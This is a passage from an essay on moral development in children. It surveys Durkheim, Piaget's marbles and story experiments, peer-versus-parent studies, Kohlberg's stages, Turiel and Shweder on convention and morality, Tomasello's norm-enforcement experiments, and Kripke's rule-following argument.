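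An experimenter could also test the importance of obedience by having an adult insist on a pointless rule, such as touching one's nose before each turn. If Baldwin is right, children who had obeyed this rule should demand it of others about as firmly as they demand the rules that the game needs, whereas if Dewey is right, they should mostly let others skip it. A child who insists on nose-touching may assume that it has some purpose she hasn't worked out, so the experimenter would first have to let her see that the game runs just as well without it.

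The answer may also vary with age. A two-year-old can copy and obey her father long before she can follow three roles at once, so Baldwin could be right about toddlers and Mead about schoolchildren. Baldwin's boy learns from his parents, whereas Mead's first baseman learns from his team-mates, and Piaget would argue that this difference matters more than the mechanism.

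## Does morality come from authority or from equals?

Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, lectured to French schoolteachers after the state had taken religion out of its schools. He had to explain how a teacher could give children a morality without appealing to God. In *Moral Education*, lectures published in 1925 after his death, he answered that society has its own moral authority and that the teacher speaks for it. Piaget thought that a teacher who followed this advice would mostly teach obedience, and that children learn justice from one another.

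### Durkheim's three elements of morality

Durkheim held that morality consists of discipline, attachment to a group, and autonomy.

*Discipline* combines regular conduct with a sense of duty. A disciplined girl waits her turn whatever her mood, and she does so because she thinks she should, not just out of habit. As Boote (2002) explains in *Durkheim's Naturalistic Moral Education*, Durkheim thought discipline useful because people could not keep a complex society going if they had to negotiate every encounter from scratch. He also thought it keeps people's desires in proportion to what they can get. He blamed a lack of such limits for the high share of suicides in France's industrial and commercial professions.

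*Attachment* to a group gives discipline a purpose. Durkheim thought an act is moral only if it serves a collective interest, so a bargain that leaves two traders better off is morally neutral. He therefore thought children need emotional ties to groups such as their family, class and country, so that they come to care about the group's aims as their own.

Durkheim used *autonomy* to mean that a person understands why a rule is necessary and accepts it "with full knowledge of the facts", although he did not think individuals make the rules they live by. A sailor can't change the tides, but he can plan around them once he understands them. Similarly, a girl who sees that two children on a ladder may knock each other off can accept a one-at-a-time rule as her own, although adults made it. Durkheim concluded that to teach morality "is neither to preach nor to indoctrinate; it is to explain".

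The comparison with nature works for the ladder because the rule has a good reason behind it. Suppose instead that boys always go first. The girl may learn exactly how this rule began. Perhaps some older boys once drove the girls away and nobody stopped them. She would understand the rule fully and still have no reason to accept it. Unlike the tides, this rule is something the children could change.

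Durkheim did allow for dissent. According to Boote, he thought an autonomous person might break a norm if she thoroughly understood her society's needs and acted for its benefit, citing Socrates and Christ as examples. But he also thought reason cannot explain all of social life, so schools have to instil some faith that society's ways are good. A girl who has learned this faith well may be slow to notice that a rule serves only the boys.

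### The game of marbles

Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), agreed with Durkheim that children get rules from other people rather than inheriting them biologically, but disagreed about which people matter. He began by studying the game of marbles because Swiss boys learned it from slightly older boys, with hardly any help from adults.

Piaget gave a boy some marbles, said he had forgotten how to play, and asked the boy to teach him. He made mistakes on purpose so that the boy would correct him. Then he asked the boy to invent a new rule and asked whether other children would accept it, whether it would be fair, and where the existing rules had come from.

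He described four stages in how boys *practise* the rules:

1. Toddlers handle the marbles as they please, often in little private rituals.
2. From somewhere between two and five, boys copy what they have seen older boys do. They play beside each other without trying to win, or they all win at once.
3. From about seven or eight, they compete and therefore need common rules, but boys who play together still give different accounts of the rules when questioned separately.
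4. From about eleven or twelve, they know the rules in detail, agree on them, and enjoy working out what to do in unusual cases.

Their *understanding* of the rules goes through three stages. Very young children do not regard the rules as binding. Then, until about nine or ten, children treat the rules as sacred, handed down by fathers or by God, and think it wrong to change them. After that, they see a rule as an agreement that the players can change if everyone consents. One ten-year-old, who had not quite reached this point, invented a rule and said that his friends would all like it, but he still thought that playing by it would be cheating because he had made it up.

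Five-year-old boys who said that nobody could ever change the rules broke them constantly without noticing. Piaget took this to show that reverence for a rule and the ability to follow it with other people develop separately. One weakness of the interviews is that a grown man asked whether the rules could change, so the boys may have told him what they thought adults like to hear.

### Broken cups and tall stories

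Piaget also told children pairs of stories and asked which child was naughtier. In one pair, John is called to dinner and opens a door, not knowing that a tray of 15 cups is behind it, and breaks them all. Henry climbs on a chair to take some jam while his mother is out and knocks over one cup. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, reports that children under six typically thought John was naughtier because he broke more, while older children chose Henry because he was sneaking jam. Piaget himself found both kinds of answer until about ten, sometimes from the same child.

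He found much the same with lies. In one story, a boy says he saw a dog as big as a cow. In another, a boy falsely tells his mother that his teacher gave him good marks. Younger children tended to think the lie about the dog was worse because no dog is that big. Older children thought the lie about the marks was worse because the mother might believe it.

Piaget called the younger children's attitude *moral realism*. He thought that children up to about seven or eight do not separate moral laws from physical ones. They think the sun stays away at night because it is not allowed out, and that boats float because they are supposed to. If a moral rule is like the law of gravity, intentions make no difference to whether someone has broken it. In these children's view, a child who says something untrue by mistake has told a lie, just as a person who trips falls however careful he was.

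But the stories do not show that young children ignore intentions. John means well but does a lot of damage, while Henry does little damage while trying to take jam. A child who picks John as the naughtier boy may have noticed Henry's motive but thought the 14 extra broken cups mattered more. Neither boy means to break anything, so children have to weigh Henry's motive for taking jam against accidental damage. Each story also ends with the damage, the part a young child is most likely to remember. *The Assessment of Moral Reasoning in Preschool Children* describes a revised test that addressed such problems by varying the complexity of the stories and the order in which children heard about intention and consequence.

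A fairer test changes the intention while keeping the outcome the same. In 1980 the psychologist Sharon Nelson told children about a boy who throws a ball, either to play with a friend or to hit him in anger. The friend either catches the ball or is hit on the head. Even three-year-olds judged the boy more favourably when he meant well, especially if pictures made his motive clear, although the outcome also mattered a good deal to them. Children seem to give intentions more weight as they grow older, but they start considering them well before the age Piaget's stories suggest.

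This is also a problem for Piaget's explanation. He thought that cooperation forces children to consider other points of view, which makes intentions matter more to them than results. A three-year-old has hardly begun to cooperate in his sense, so cooperation can at most strengthen a concern for intentions that she already has.

### Fairness against authority

Other stories set fairness against an adult's orders. In one, a mother asks her two children to share the housework. One runs off to play, and the mother tells the other to do all of it. Piaget asked whether this was fair.

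Piaget used children's answers to such questions to distinguish three periods in their ideas of justice. Up to about seven or eight, children think whatever an adult requires is fair, so the child who stayed behind should do the work. Between about eight and eleven, they put equality above obedience and object to the order. Around eleven or twelve, they begin to adjust equality to each person's situation, for example by making allowances for younger children. The girl at the slide reasons this way when she thinks a boy on crutches should not have to keep his place in a strict line.

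Children's views of punishment also changed with age. Piaget told them about a boy who steals apples and then falls into the water when a rotten bridge gives way beneath him. More than three quarters of the children under eight believed that things themselves punish wrongdoing in this way, but fewer older children did. The older children also preferred punishments that restored equality, such as taking back the marbles a cheat had won, to punishments that merely hurt.

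Six- and seven-year-olds said it was naughty to hit back, though they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds thought it only fair. Some children went on to see a problem with hitting back. One ten-year-old preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget thought this boy had discovered that reciprocity can continue indefinitely when people treat each other as they would like to be treated, but not when they exchange blows.

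Even the youngest children thought adults could do wrong. They called it unfair when an adult punished someone for something they hadn't done, or forbade something the adult had previously allowed. Piaget fitted this into his account by saying that these adults had broken their own rules. That may be so, but a child who can judge her mother by her mother's own rules already has some idea of fairness distinct from obedience.

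### Two kinds of respect

Piaget explained these changes by two kinds of respect. *Unilateral respect* is a child's respect for a superior, usually a parent, whom the child both loves and fears. Following his colleague Pierre Bovet, Piaget held that any command from someone the child respects in this way becomes a duty, even if the child does not know the reason for it. She has to have a bath before bed just as pebbles have to sink. In this form of morality, called heteronomy, being good means doing what the adult wants.

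*Mutual respect* is the respect between equals. If two boys of the same age disagree about a shot, neither can order the other to give way, so each has to offer a reason the other might accept. If one of them lies about where his marble stopped, the game breaks down. Each can therefore discover for himself why honesty matters, and wants to treat the other as he would like to be treated. Piaget thought autonomy begins with this kind of respect.

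Piaget described a phase between the two, in which a child obeys the rule itself instead of the person who laid it down. She thinks lying would be wrong even if nobody punished it. Baldwin's boy, alone with the apple, had reached about this point. Piaget considered this only half of autonomy, because the child still sees the rule as imposed from outside.

Piaget did not think any amount of constraint could fully develop a child's sense of justice. In his view, justice depends on equality, and people can only be equals in the relevant sense if they consent freely. A father who orders his daughter to divide a cake evenly may get an even division, but she learns that "fair" means what her father ordered. Piaget concluded that adult authority weakens the essence of justice even when the adult's orders are just. He was scathing about the average parent, and suggested observing families on trains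 on Sunday evenings, when, he said, parents give one contradictory order after another and try to catch their children misbehaving instead of preventing it. He admitted that he had no systematic evidence for this.

But Piaget also says that an adult who practises reciprocity with a child has an enormous influence on the child's sense of justice. A father who discusses how to divide a cake and listens to the child's answer therefore counts as cooperating, not constraining. The claim that constraint alone cannot produce autonomy is then almost true by definition, because whenever an adult helps a child become autonomous, Piaget can call what the adult did cooperation.

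Piaget's causal claim, that children learn justice mainly from their equals, could turn out to be false. His main evidence is that children of ten to twelve organize their own groups much better than children of five to seven, and also care more about equality. But the older children have also had five more years of school, talk better and remember more. Groups of children are also not always groups of equals. Piaget himself found that young children let the authority of older ones outweigh equality. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* groups siblings with peers as more equal to a child than parents are, but an older sibling may not be much of an equal either.

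### Comparing parents with peers

An experiment can separate the effect of equals from the effect of age by having some children talk to a peer and others to a parent. Kruger did this in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning* (1992) with 48 girls whose average age was between eight and nine. Each girl discussed two moral dilemmas with either another girl her age or her mother, and the pair had to try to agree. Kruger tested the girls' moral reasoning before and after, and those who had talked to another girl reasoned at a higher level afterwards than those who had talked to their mother.

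This supports Piaget, but it concerns the effect of only two conversations, while parents influence their children over years. In a study published in 2000, Lawrence Walker, Karl Hennig and Tobias Krettenauer had children in late childhood and mid-adolescence discuss moral dilemmas with a parent and with a friend, then tracked their moral reasoning over several years. As Ray (2025) reports in *Parents and Peers*, they concluded that both relationships contribute to moral development, in different ways.

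How people talked seems to have mattered a lot. Children developed slowly if their parents lectured them and gave their own opinions, and faster if their parents drew out their reasoning with Socratic questions. Conversations in which friends asked for each other's opinions and checked that they had understood them were also linked to faster development. These are correlations, and a child who already reasons well may be easier to question than to lecture. Still, they count against simply ranking peers above parents. They also fit Piaget's remark about adults who practise reciprocity, because a parent who asks and listens treats the child more like an equal.

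Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2019), in *Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas*, studied the conversations of younger children. Their 72 participants were four or six years old, and each discussed three picture stories with either a familiar playmate or their mother. In one story, two children promise each other to stay on a see-saw until lunch, but then a third child asks for a push on the swings. One of the two keeps the promise and the other goes to help. The participant and their partner had to divide five gemstones between the two characters according to who had done the right thing. Because five is odd, they could not avoid choosing by splitting the gemstones equally.

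At both ages, children disagreed and gave reasons for their own views more often with a playmate than with their mother. Mothers adapted to the child's age, for example by talking more about general moral norms with six-year-olds, but they nearly always treated the conversation as a chance to teach. Mammen and colleagues suggest that children see their mothers' moral judgments mostly as non-negotiable, and those they discuss with peers as personal beliefs open to negotiation. That interpretation is reasonable, but a child may also keep quiet because she thinks her mother knows more about promises. The study recorded how the children argued and did not test whether arguing improved their judgment.

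Children often disagree with their mothers' moral verdicts, even if those verdicts seem non-negotiable. *Early ethics* (2026) compared the answers of mothers and their preschool children to five dilemmas. Mothers and their own children agreed 56 percent of the time, against 48 percent for mothers and children paired at random. This small difference disappeared when the researchers looked at each dilemma separately. Most of the children were hospital patients with chronic illnesses, so the result may not hold for others.

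These studies all measure what children say about dilemmas, so they don't show whether peers or parents have more influence on what children do, such as giving up a turn when they would rather go first.

### Why neither relation may be enough

Ray argues on philosophical grounds that a child needs both authority and equals. He starts from Kant's idea that an autonomous person gives laws to herself and obeys them, and asks how a child could come to see herself as doing both.

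A child learns to obey from her parents. Ray follows Velleman on how she takes in the authority of parents she admires, and thinks this gives the child some control over her impulses. But her parents can always overrule her. She has to wear a seat belt whatever she thinks about it, and "because I said so" can end the discussion. Even if her parents act entirely for her good, she experiences the rules as made by somebody else. Ray calls this the *paternalism problem*. The voice the child has taken in is still her parents', so she cannot yet regard its laws as her own.

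Peers could solve this problem, because players have to agree on the rules of a game. But Ray thinks Piaget could not explain how children become able to agree. Piaget distinguished the rules of a particular game, which players can change, from the rules that make cooperation possible, such as valuing effort over easy gains. If children must accept these deeper rules before they can cooperate, the rules cannot come from cooperation. Piaget dismissed this difficulty as "purely formal". He later claimed that two or three people who had lived their whole lives on a desert island would necessarily arrive at the idea of justice. Ray replies that children with no control over their impulses could not really consent to a rule, so their agreement would mean nothing.

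His solution is that children get self-control from their parents and learn from their peers that it is their own. Suppose a girl wants three shots each at marbles and a boy wants four. She can't order him to accept three, so she has to treat him as someone whose consent counts. She notices that he treats her the same way and begins to see herself as someone who can make rules. Their parents may also have taught them different rules, such as "finders keepers" and "ask first." When neither can win by quoting a parent, both learn that parents are fallible and start looking for a rule they themselves can accept.

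This account persuasively explains how the two relations could fit together, but it does not show that a child needs to idealize a parent. The circle in Piaget's account could also be a gradual process. Two toddlers who roll a ball back and forth have cooperated a little without first agreeing on anything, and they may find it easier to cooperate the next time. If Adam Smith was right that schoolmates teach self-command, peers can also supply part of what Ray credits to parents. Toddlers still need someone to feed and protect them, but depending on an adult is not the same as internalizing that adult's authority.

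Ray allows that other people can take over either role. A child in foster care may have no stable parent, and a child in a small village may have no playmates, but each needs somebody to act as an authority and somebody to act as an equal. His argument is therefore about two kinds of relationship, and a child can have both with the same person. A father who makes his daughter wear a seat belt can still argue with her over the rules of marbles, and accept her version if she has the better reasons.

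## What have later studies of children shown?

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who began extending Piaget's work in the 1950s, thought that chances to see things from another person's perspective drive moral development, whether a parent or a playmate provides them. For example, when a father and daughter argue about the rules of marbles, each has to consider how the game looks to the other. Elliot Turiel, who had worked with Kohlberg, came to think that both Kohlberg and Piaget had underestimated small children. The psychologist Michael Tomasello studied what children do when somebody breaks a rule.

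### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg told people about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has a medicine that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg cared less about whether people approved than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages:

1. *Punishment.* Heinz should not steal, because he will go to prison.
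2. *Exchange.* He should steal if he wants his wife back, and she may do as much for him one day.
3. *Approval.* A good husband would steal it, and people would think him heartless if he didn't.
4. *Social order.* He should not steal, because a society can't hold together if people break the law whenever they feel strongly.
5. *Social contract.* He should steal, because people accept laws in order to protect their rights, and the right to life comes before property.
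6. *Universal principle.* He should steal, because anyone who did not know whether he would be Heinz, the wife or the druggist would put her life first.

At each stage a child considers more points of view than before. At stage 2 she sees that other people have wishes of their own, at stage 3 she sees herself as her family and friends see her, and at stage 4 she considers the case as a member of a whole society. This resembles Mead's path from play to organized games, and Kohlberg drew on both Mead and Baldwin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes the process as a kind of trial and error. Only some ways of thinking seem to work in ordinary social life, so people with very different customs arrive at similar ones.

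Kohlberg reported that children who took an active part in their peer group moved through the stages faster than isolated children. When his student Moshe Blatt led classroom discussions of dilemmas, pupils advanced by about a third of a stage on average. These findings give only modest support to the claim about role-taking, because the active children may already have been better at seeing other points of view, and Blatt's pupils also heard more advanced arguments, which they could have picked up without taking anyone's role.

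The evidence for the sequence is better. In 1983 Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported on 58 American boys whom they had interviewed every three or four years for 20 years. No boy skipped a stage, and scores fell from one interview to the next in only about 4 percent of cases. Few of the men reached stage 5, and the researchers found so little sign of stage 6 that they dropped it from the scoring manual. However, the results were this orderly partly because of the scoring method. Under an earlier version, some participants had seemed to slip back in their college years, and Kohlberg's team revised the scoring partly for that reason.

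In a 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries, John Snarey found the early stages almost everywhere. He found stage 5 in nearly all urban populations but in no tribal or village communities. Kohlberg could attribute this difference to villagers having less need to take the viewpoint of strangers in large institutions. Snarey suspected that the scoring also missed principled reasons that appeal to the community instead of individual rights.

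Even if everyone moved through Kohlberg's stages in order, this would show only that stage 5 comes later than stage 4, not that it is better. Kohlberg needed moral philosophy to show that stage 5 is better, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that researchers had already used it to design the dilemmas and the scoring categories.

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his scheme from interviews with boys. She compared two eleven-year-olds. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might be in prison when his wife next fell ill, and thought the couple should talk to the druggist or borrow the money. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought she was reasoning from care and trying to keep relationships intact.

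Later reviews found little difference between the sexes on Kohlberg's scale. A meta-analysis by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde in 2000 found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men (by 0.28 standard deviations) and justice reasoning slightly less (by 0.19). Gilligan seems to have exaggerated the difference, but she may still be right that Kohlberg's scale undervalues care. Amy considers the druggist and the couple's future, so her role-taking does not seem less advanced than Jake's.

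Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, argue that Kohlberg and Turiel followed Kant too closely. Both psychologists treat morality as a set of formal rules about how people should treat one another, which leaves out private matters such as being honest with oneself. Campbell and Christopher quote one philosopher's remark that "a world of Robinson Crusoes has no need for a morality". Kant disagreed, since he counted drinking oneself into a stupor as a breach of duty. Campbell and Christopher prefer Aristotle's view that morality concerns how to live a good human life, so even a castaway could live well or badly.

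If this objection is right, these studies cannot show that all of morality develops through dealings with other people, because the researchers left out the cases most likely to prove otherwise. The objection does not affect their findings about harm and fairness.

### Turiel's question about rules

Piaget and Kohlberg thought that young children confuse morality with convention and treat everything adults insist on as equally binding. Turiel devised questions to test this. If a child says it is wrong to hit, the interviewer asks whether hitting would be all right at a school with no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. The interviewer then asks the same about breaking a convention, such as sitting in one's own place at snack time.

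In a study published in 1981, Judith Smetana put questions like these to American nursery-school children aged two and a half to almost five. They tended to say that hitting, shoving and taking another child's apple would be wrong even without a rule. They were more willing to accept sitting in the wrong place, or skipping grace before a snack, if no rule forbade it. Dahl and Srinivasan add that by about age three children can explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts.

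Larry Nucci asked Amish and Mennonite children and teenagers in the United States whether working on a Sunday or hitting would be all right if God had made no rule about it. Virtually all of them said that working would be, but more than 80 percent said that hitting would still be wrong. Most of them, then, believed in divine commands but did not think that these commands made hitting wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that their moral sense was only obedience. It doesn't refute Adams's theory, which concerns what wrongness is rather than what believers think it is.

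The findings are also evidence against the view that children simply absorb the rules around them. If they did, they would have no reason to treat one rule as dispensable and another as not when the same teacher enforces both. Children might still absorb the distinction along with the rules, since adults tend to point to the victim's pain when a child hits and to cite the rule when a child sits in the wrong place. Turiel thought children work out the distinction from the events themselves. A child who gets hit cries whether or not there is a rule, but nothing happens when somebody sits in the wrong chair unless people care about the seating.

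Both explanations are social, and it is hard to tell from the interviews which is right. But the interviews do rule out the idea that children learn only a list of forbidden acts.

Most of the acts in these interviews are also fairly simple. Dahl and Srinivasan cite a cross-cultural study by Yazdi and colleagues (2026) for the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. But children in different cultures disagree about using force to defend one's honour or to follow an authority's orders. When somebody offers a reason for the violence, children's judgments may therefore be less independent of authority than Turiel found.

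### The haircut and the chicken

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged Turiel in 1987. They asked children and adults in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, and in Chicago about 39 acts. In one, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. Brahman children ranked this among the most serious offences. Many people in Bhubaneswar also condemned a widow who eats fish several times a week. They said that such acts would be wrong anywhere and that a majority vote could not make them right. Turiel's method classifies these answers as moral. Americans saw nothing wrong with either act.

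The two groups agreed that some acts were wrong, including breaking promises and kicking a harmless animal. But Indian five-year-olds already judged more like Indian adults than like American five-year-olds. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that not all children discover the line between morality and convention for themselves. They thought the distinction was specific to cultures that see society as an arrangement between individuals.

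Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed more about facts than about morality. Many people in Bhubaneswar believed that the son's conduct would harm his father's soul, and that fish would arouse the widow's desires and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. An American who believed this might well condemn the haircut too. In 1991, Cecilia Wainryb tested the general idea by asking young people to judge acts under different factual assumptions. Most changed their judgments when the assumptions did.

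This reply explains the haircut well, but it could explain almost any prohibition, because one can nearly always find a belief in some unseen harm behind it. In a study published in 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias therefore asked people about acts meant to harm nobody, such as using an old national flag to clean a toilet. Many poorer participants in Brazil and the United States called such acts wrong everywhere, even when they said that nobody was hurt. As with Haidt's later interviews, though, participants may not have believed that the acts were harmless.

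Children in India also distinguish between kinds of rules. In a 2019 study by Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl, Hindu and Muslim children there mostly thought that each religion's rules applied only to its own followers, but that rules against harming people applied to everyone. These children were older than the youngest children Shweder studied and lived alongside another religion, which may have taught them the difference.

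The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A child in Bhubaneswar learns from her community that eating chicken can harm the dead, so even on Turiel's account, much of what she condemns comes from the community. The two sides still disagree about whether her concern about harm comes from the community too. Dahl and Srinivasan think researchers will have to test how children in different places acquire their views, not just describe how those views differ.

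### From "we two" to "we all"

Interviews miss much of what small children understand, because they require children to talk about rules. Tomasello's theory, which he set out in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), starts from joint activity. It can be illustrated by two children who build a tower:

1. They make a *joint commitment*. They agree to build the tower together, and each now relies on the other.
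2. They see that each role has its own requirements, whoever fills it. Whoever holds the base must keep it still, and they could swap.
3. Each may hold the other to the agreement. If the girl at the base wanders off, the boy can complain, and she has reason to accept the complaint because she would make it herself in his place.
4. The child extends this from "we two" to everyone in her group. She now thinks that there is a right way for *us* to do things, and that anyone may correct anyone else.
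5. She applies the group's standard to herself, and feels guilty when she falls short.

The early steps have some experimental support. Maria Gräfenhain, Tomasello and colleagues found in 2009 that three- and four-year-olds who had explicitly agreed to play with an adult were more likely to signal that they were leaving when something better tempted them away. In another of their experiments, the adult stopped playing. Three-year-olds were more likely to try to bring her back if she had agreed to play with them, but the agreement made no clear difference for two-year-olds. Katharina Hamann and colleagues reported in 2011 that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally after working for them together than after a windfall or after working side by side. The extension to the whole group is harder to test. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* notes that apes sometimes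 break up fights, but mainly when the fighting threatens to harm the ape that steps in. A test therefore has to check whether children correct other people's mistakes even when the children themselves aren't harmed.

### A puppet's mistake

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello devised such a test in *The Sources of Normativity: Young Children's Awareness of the Normative Structure of Games* (2008). An experimenter showed children a made-up game called "daxing", in which players use a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then announced that he would dax, and tilted the board. In a control version, the experimenter presented pushing and tilting as equally good things to do, and Max tilted the board after saying only that he would show the child something.

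The 24 three-year-olds said things like "It does not go like this!" significantly more often when tilting was a mistake. The 24 two-year-olds showed this difference only on a broader measure that also counted simple orders, such as "Take the stick!"

In the control version, however, the children had not learned a rule, so Rakoczy and colleagues taught another 24 three-year-olds a game with building blocks and let all of them play it. Max then built something with the blocks. The children protested if he had said he was going to dax, but mostly let him continue if he had said he was going to build. A child who only wanted people to use the blocks in her favourite way would have objected both times. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call this an agent-neutral grasp of norms, meaning that the child takes the rule to bind anyone who plays.

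In *Young children's protest* (2015), Brandl, Esken and colleagues point out that Max also does something other than what he announced. A child may protest because Max's words and actions don't match, much as she might if he said "I'm going to jump" and sat down. She may also protest because she thinks he needs help or has disobeyed the adult who taught the game. Children who had corrected Max's clumsiness in a warm-up task protested more in the test, so some who kept quiet may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to object.

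Brandl and colleagues discuss a study of property by Federico Rossano and colleagues (2011) that avoids all three problems. A puppet took things that belonged either to the child or to somebody else. Two-year-olds protested mainly when the things were their own, while three-year-olds also protested when they were somebody else's. The girl at the slide does something similar when she objects on another child's behalf.

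In a 2012 study, three-year-olds objected to a puppet's moral offences whether or not it belonged to their group, but enforced the rules of a game only on group members. This matches Turiel's distinction, and the children drew it without an interviewer questioning them. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study set in the Congo Basin, cites experiments in which five-year-olds made up their own norms in new cooperative games and, in a competitive game, protested at breaches that would have helped them win. Self-interest does not easily explain those protests.

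Authority does not explain everything either. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds at a pretend tea party chose the items they liked best, then heard somebody recommend different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker said that people always use the alternative than when the speaker called it a personal favourite. It made no difference whether the speaker was an adult or a child. Still, the children followed the norm only 28 percent of the time.

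### Do children everywhere enforce norms?

Nearly all this work used children in Europe and North America. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, including urban ones in Argentina, Germany and India and rural ones in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. Some children learned to sort blocks by colour and others by shape. Each child acting as an observer first watched a child who had learned the same rule, and later one who had learned the other rule. Neither child knew that their rules differed.

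Observers stepped in about three and a half times as often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rule. Every observer saw this situation last, so some may have grown bolder by then, but that would not easily explain so large an increase. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the least correction among the Haiǁom of Namibia, who until recently lived as hunter-gatherers and tolerate much disobedience in children. Instead, the Haiǁom children corrected each other most, and the children in Leipzig least.

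When the children corrected each other, those in the cities cited the rule about as often as they gave orders, while those in the five rural communities mostly gave orders, such as "Don't do it." This matters for Tomasello's theory because *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* takes children's talk of how "we" do things as a sign that they care about the group's standard, not just their own wishes. A child who says only "No!" may care about the standard just as much, but her words are weaker evidence that she does.

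Correction rarely worked, and only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. Those who switched had faced 22 interventions on average, compared with nine for the rest. The rest had also learned a rule from an adult on video, and had as much reason as the observer to think they were right.

Children give up more when they share than when they correct a playmate. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) gave 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies a choice between keeping two rewards and keeping one while an anonymous person got the other. Just over half of the adults in Phoenix shared, compared with about a fifth of the Shuar adults in Ecuador and the Hadza adults in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was correct, and also if other people in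 their society thought so.

Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and reliably did so from about ten. House and colleagues also showed some children a video of an adult saying it was right to share, and others a video of an adult saying it was right to keep both rewards. The first video made children share more, and the second made them share less. In most places these effects became reliable at about six or seven, but in Berlin and Phoenix they appeared by age four. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children there may have taken the message as "what adults want them to do", which would be heteronomy rather than respect for a norm.

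A second experiment suggests some limits to adults' influence on what children think is right. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) let 603 children in six societies give up one of their own tokens to take a token from a child who had either shared or kept everything. An adult on video told some of them that it was good to punish selfishness, and others that it was good to punish sharing. The message about punishing selfishness generally had more influence. The children may have been born readier to accept that norm, or may have already learned it at home, and the experiment doesn't show which.

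### What this means for Baldwin, Mead and Piaget

None of these studies separates the effects of imitation, joint activity and role-taking, because the children usually watched an adult and then played with her. Later evidence has still strengthened or weakened several specific claims.

| Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin: a child applies a rule she has learned to everyone. | Children correct puppets and peers when they have nothing to gain, though three-year-olds may limit a game's rules to their own group. | Supported, with a limit |
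| Baldwin: a child learns right and wrong mainly by obeying. | Preschoolers condemn hitting even if adults allow it, but an adult's word does change how much children share. | Qualified |
| Mead: a child comes to judge by the standard of a whole group. | Three-year-olds treat a game's rules as binding on anyone who joins in. | Supported |
| Mead: organized games with several roles teach her to do so. | Children enforce rules years before they can follow a game like baseball. | Qualified: simpler joint activities may be enough |
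| Mead: the group's attitude comes to control what she does. | Sharing grows closer to local adults' choices from about age eight. | Supported, though other causes could contribute |
| Piaget: young children treat every rule as a sacred command. | They distinguish hitting from conventions, and let Max build if he isn't playing. | Contradicted |
| Piaget: moral thinking moves from obedience towards agreement between equals. | Kohlberg's participants moved through his stages in order, but few reached stage 5. | Qualified |
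| Piaget: children learn justice mainly from their equals. | Active members of peer groups advance faster, but Kohlberg thought adults could offer the same chances to take roles. | Undecided |

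## Can norms be inferred from what people do?

The three-year-olds who corrected Max had first watched an adult treat tilting the board as a mistake. People seldom show their rules so clearly. Suppose an anthropologist who has never seen a playground sits beside the slide for a week, writes down everything the children do, and tries to work out their norms. Her notes will fit many different rules, and some of the patterns in them won't be norms. For example, the children always climb the ladder more slowly than they slide down, but none of them thinks it would be wrong to do otherwise.

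### Endlessly many rules

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write out a series by adding 2. He reaches 1000 without a mistake and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier work fits "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" equally well.

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke built a more radical argument on this, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose a woman has only ever dealt with numbers below 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" to mean *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have said 5 to keep using the word as before.

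Kripke thought the suggestion crazy, but he argued that no fact about her rules it out. All her past answers fit both functions. If she remembers a general instruction, such as to count two heaps together, the sceptic can give "count" an odd meaning too. She cannot appeal to what she is disposed to say either, because she has no disposition to add numbers too large for her to take in. Even where she has a disposition, it establishes only what she would answer, and the sceptic is asking what she ought to answer.

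The anthropologist has a version of this problem. If she has never seen more than twelve children in the line, her notes fit both "wait your turn" and "wait your turn unless more than twelve are waiting". But her problem is milder than Kripke's. His sceptic gives the woman perfect access to everything in her own mind and behaviour, and then asks what makes it true that she meant addition. The anthropologist assumes the children follow some rule and only wants to know which, so she can reasonably guess that it is the simpler one. Kripke thought simplicity was no help against his sceptic, because it can guide a choice between two hypotheses but doesn't explain what it would mean for either to be true. Even the anthropologist can't get her preference for simple rules from her notes.

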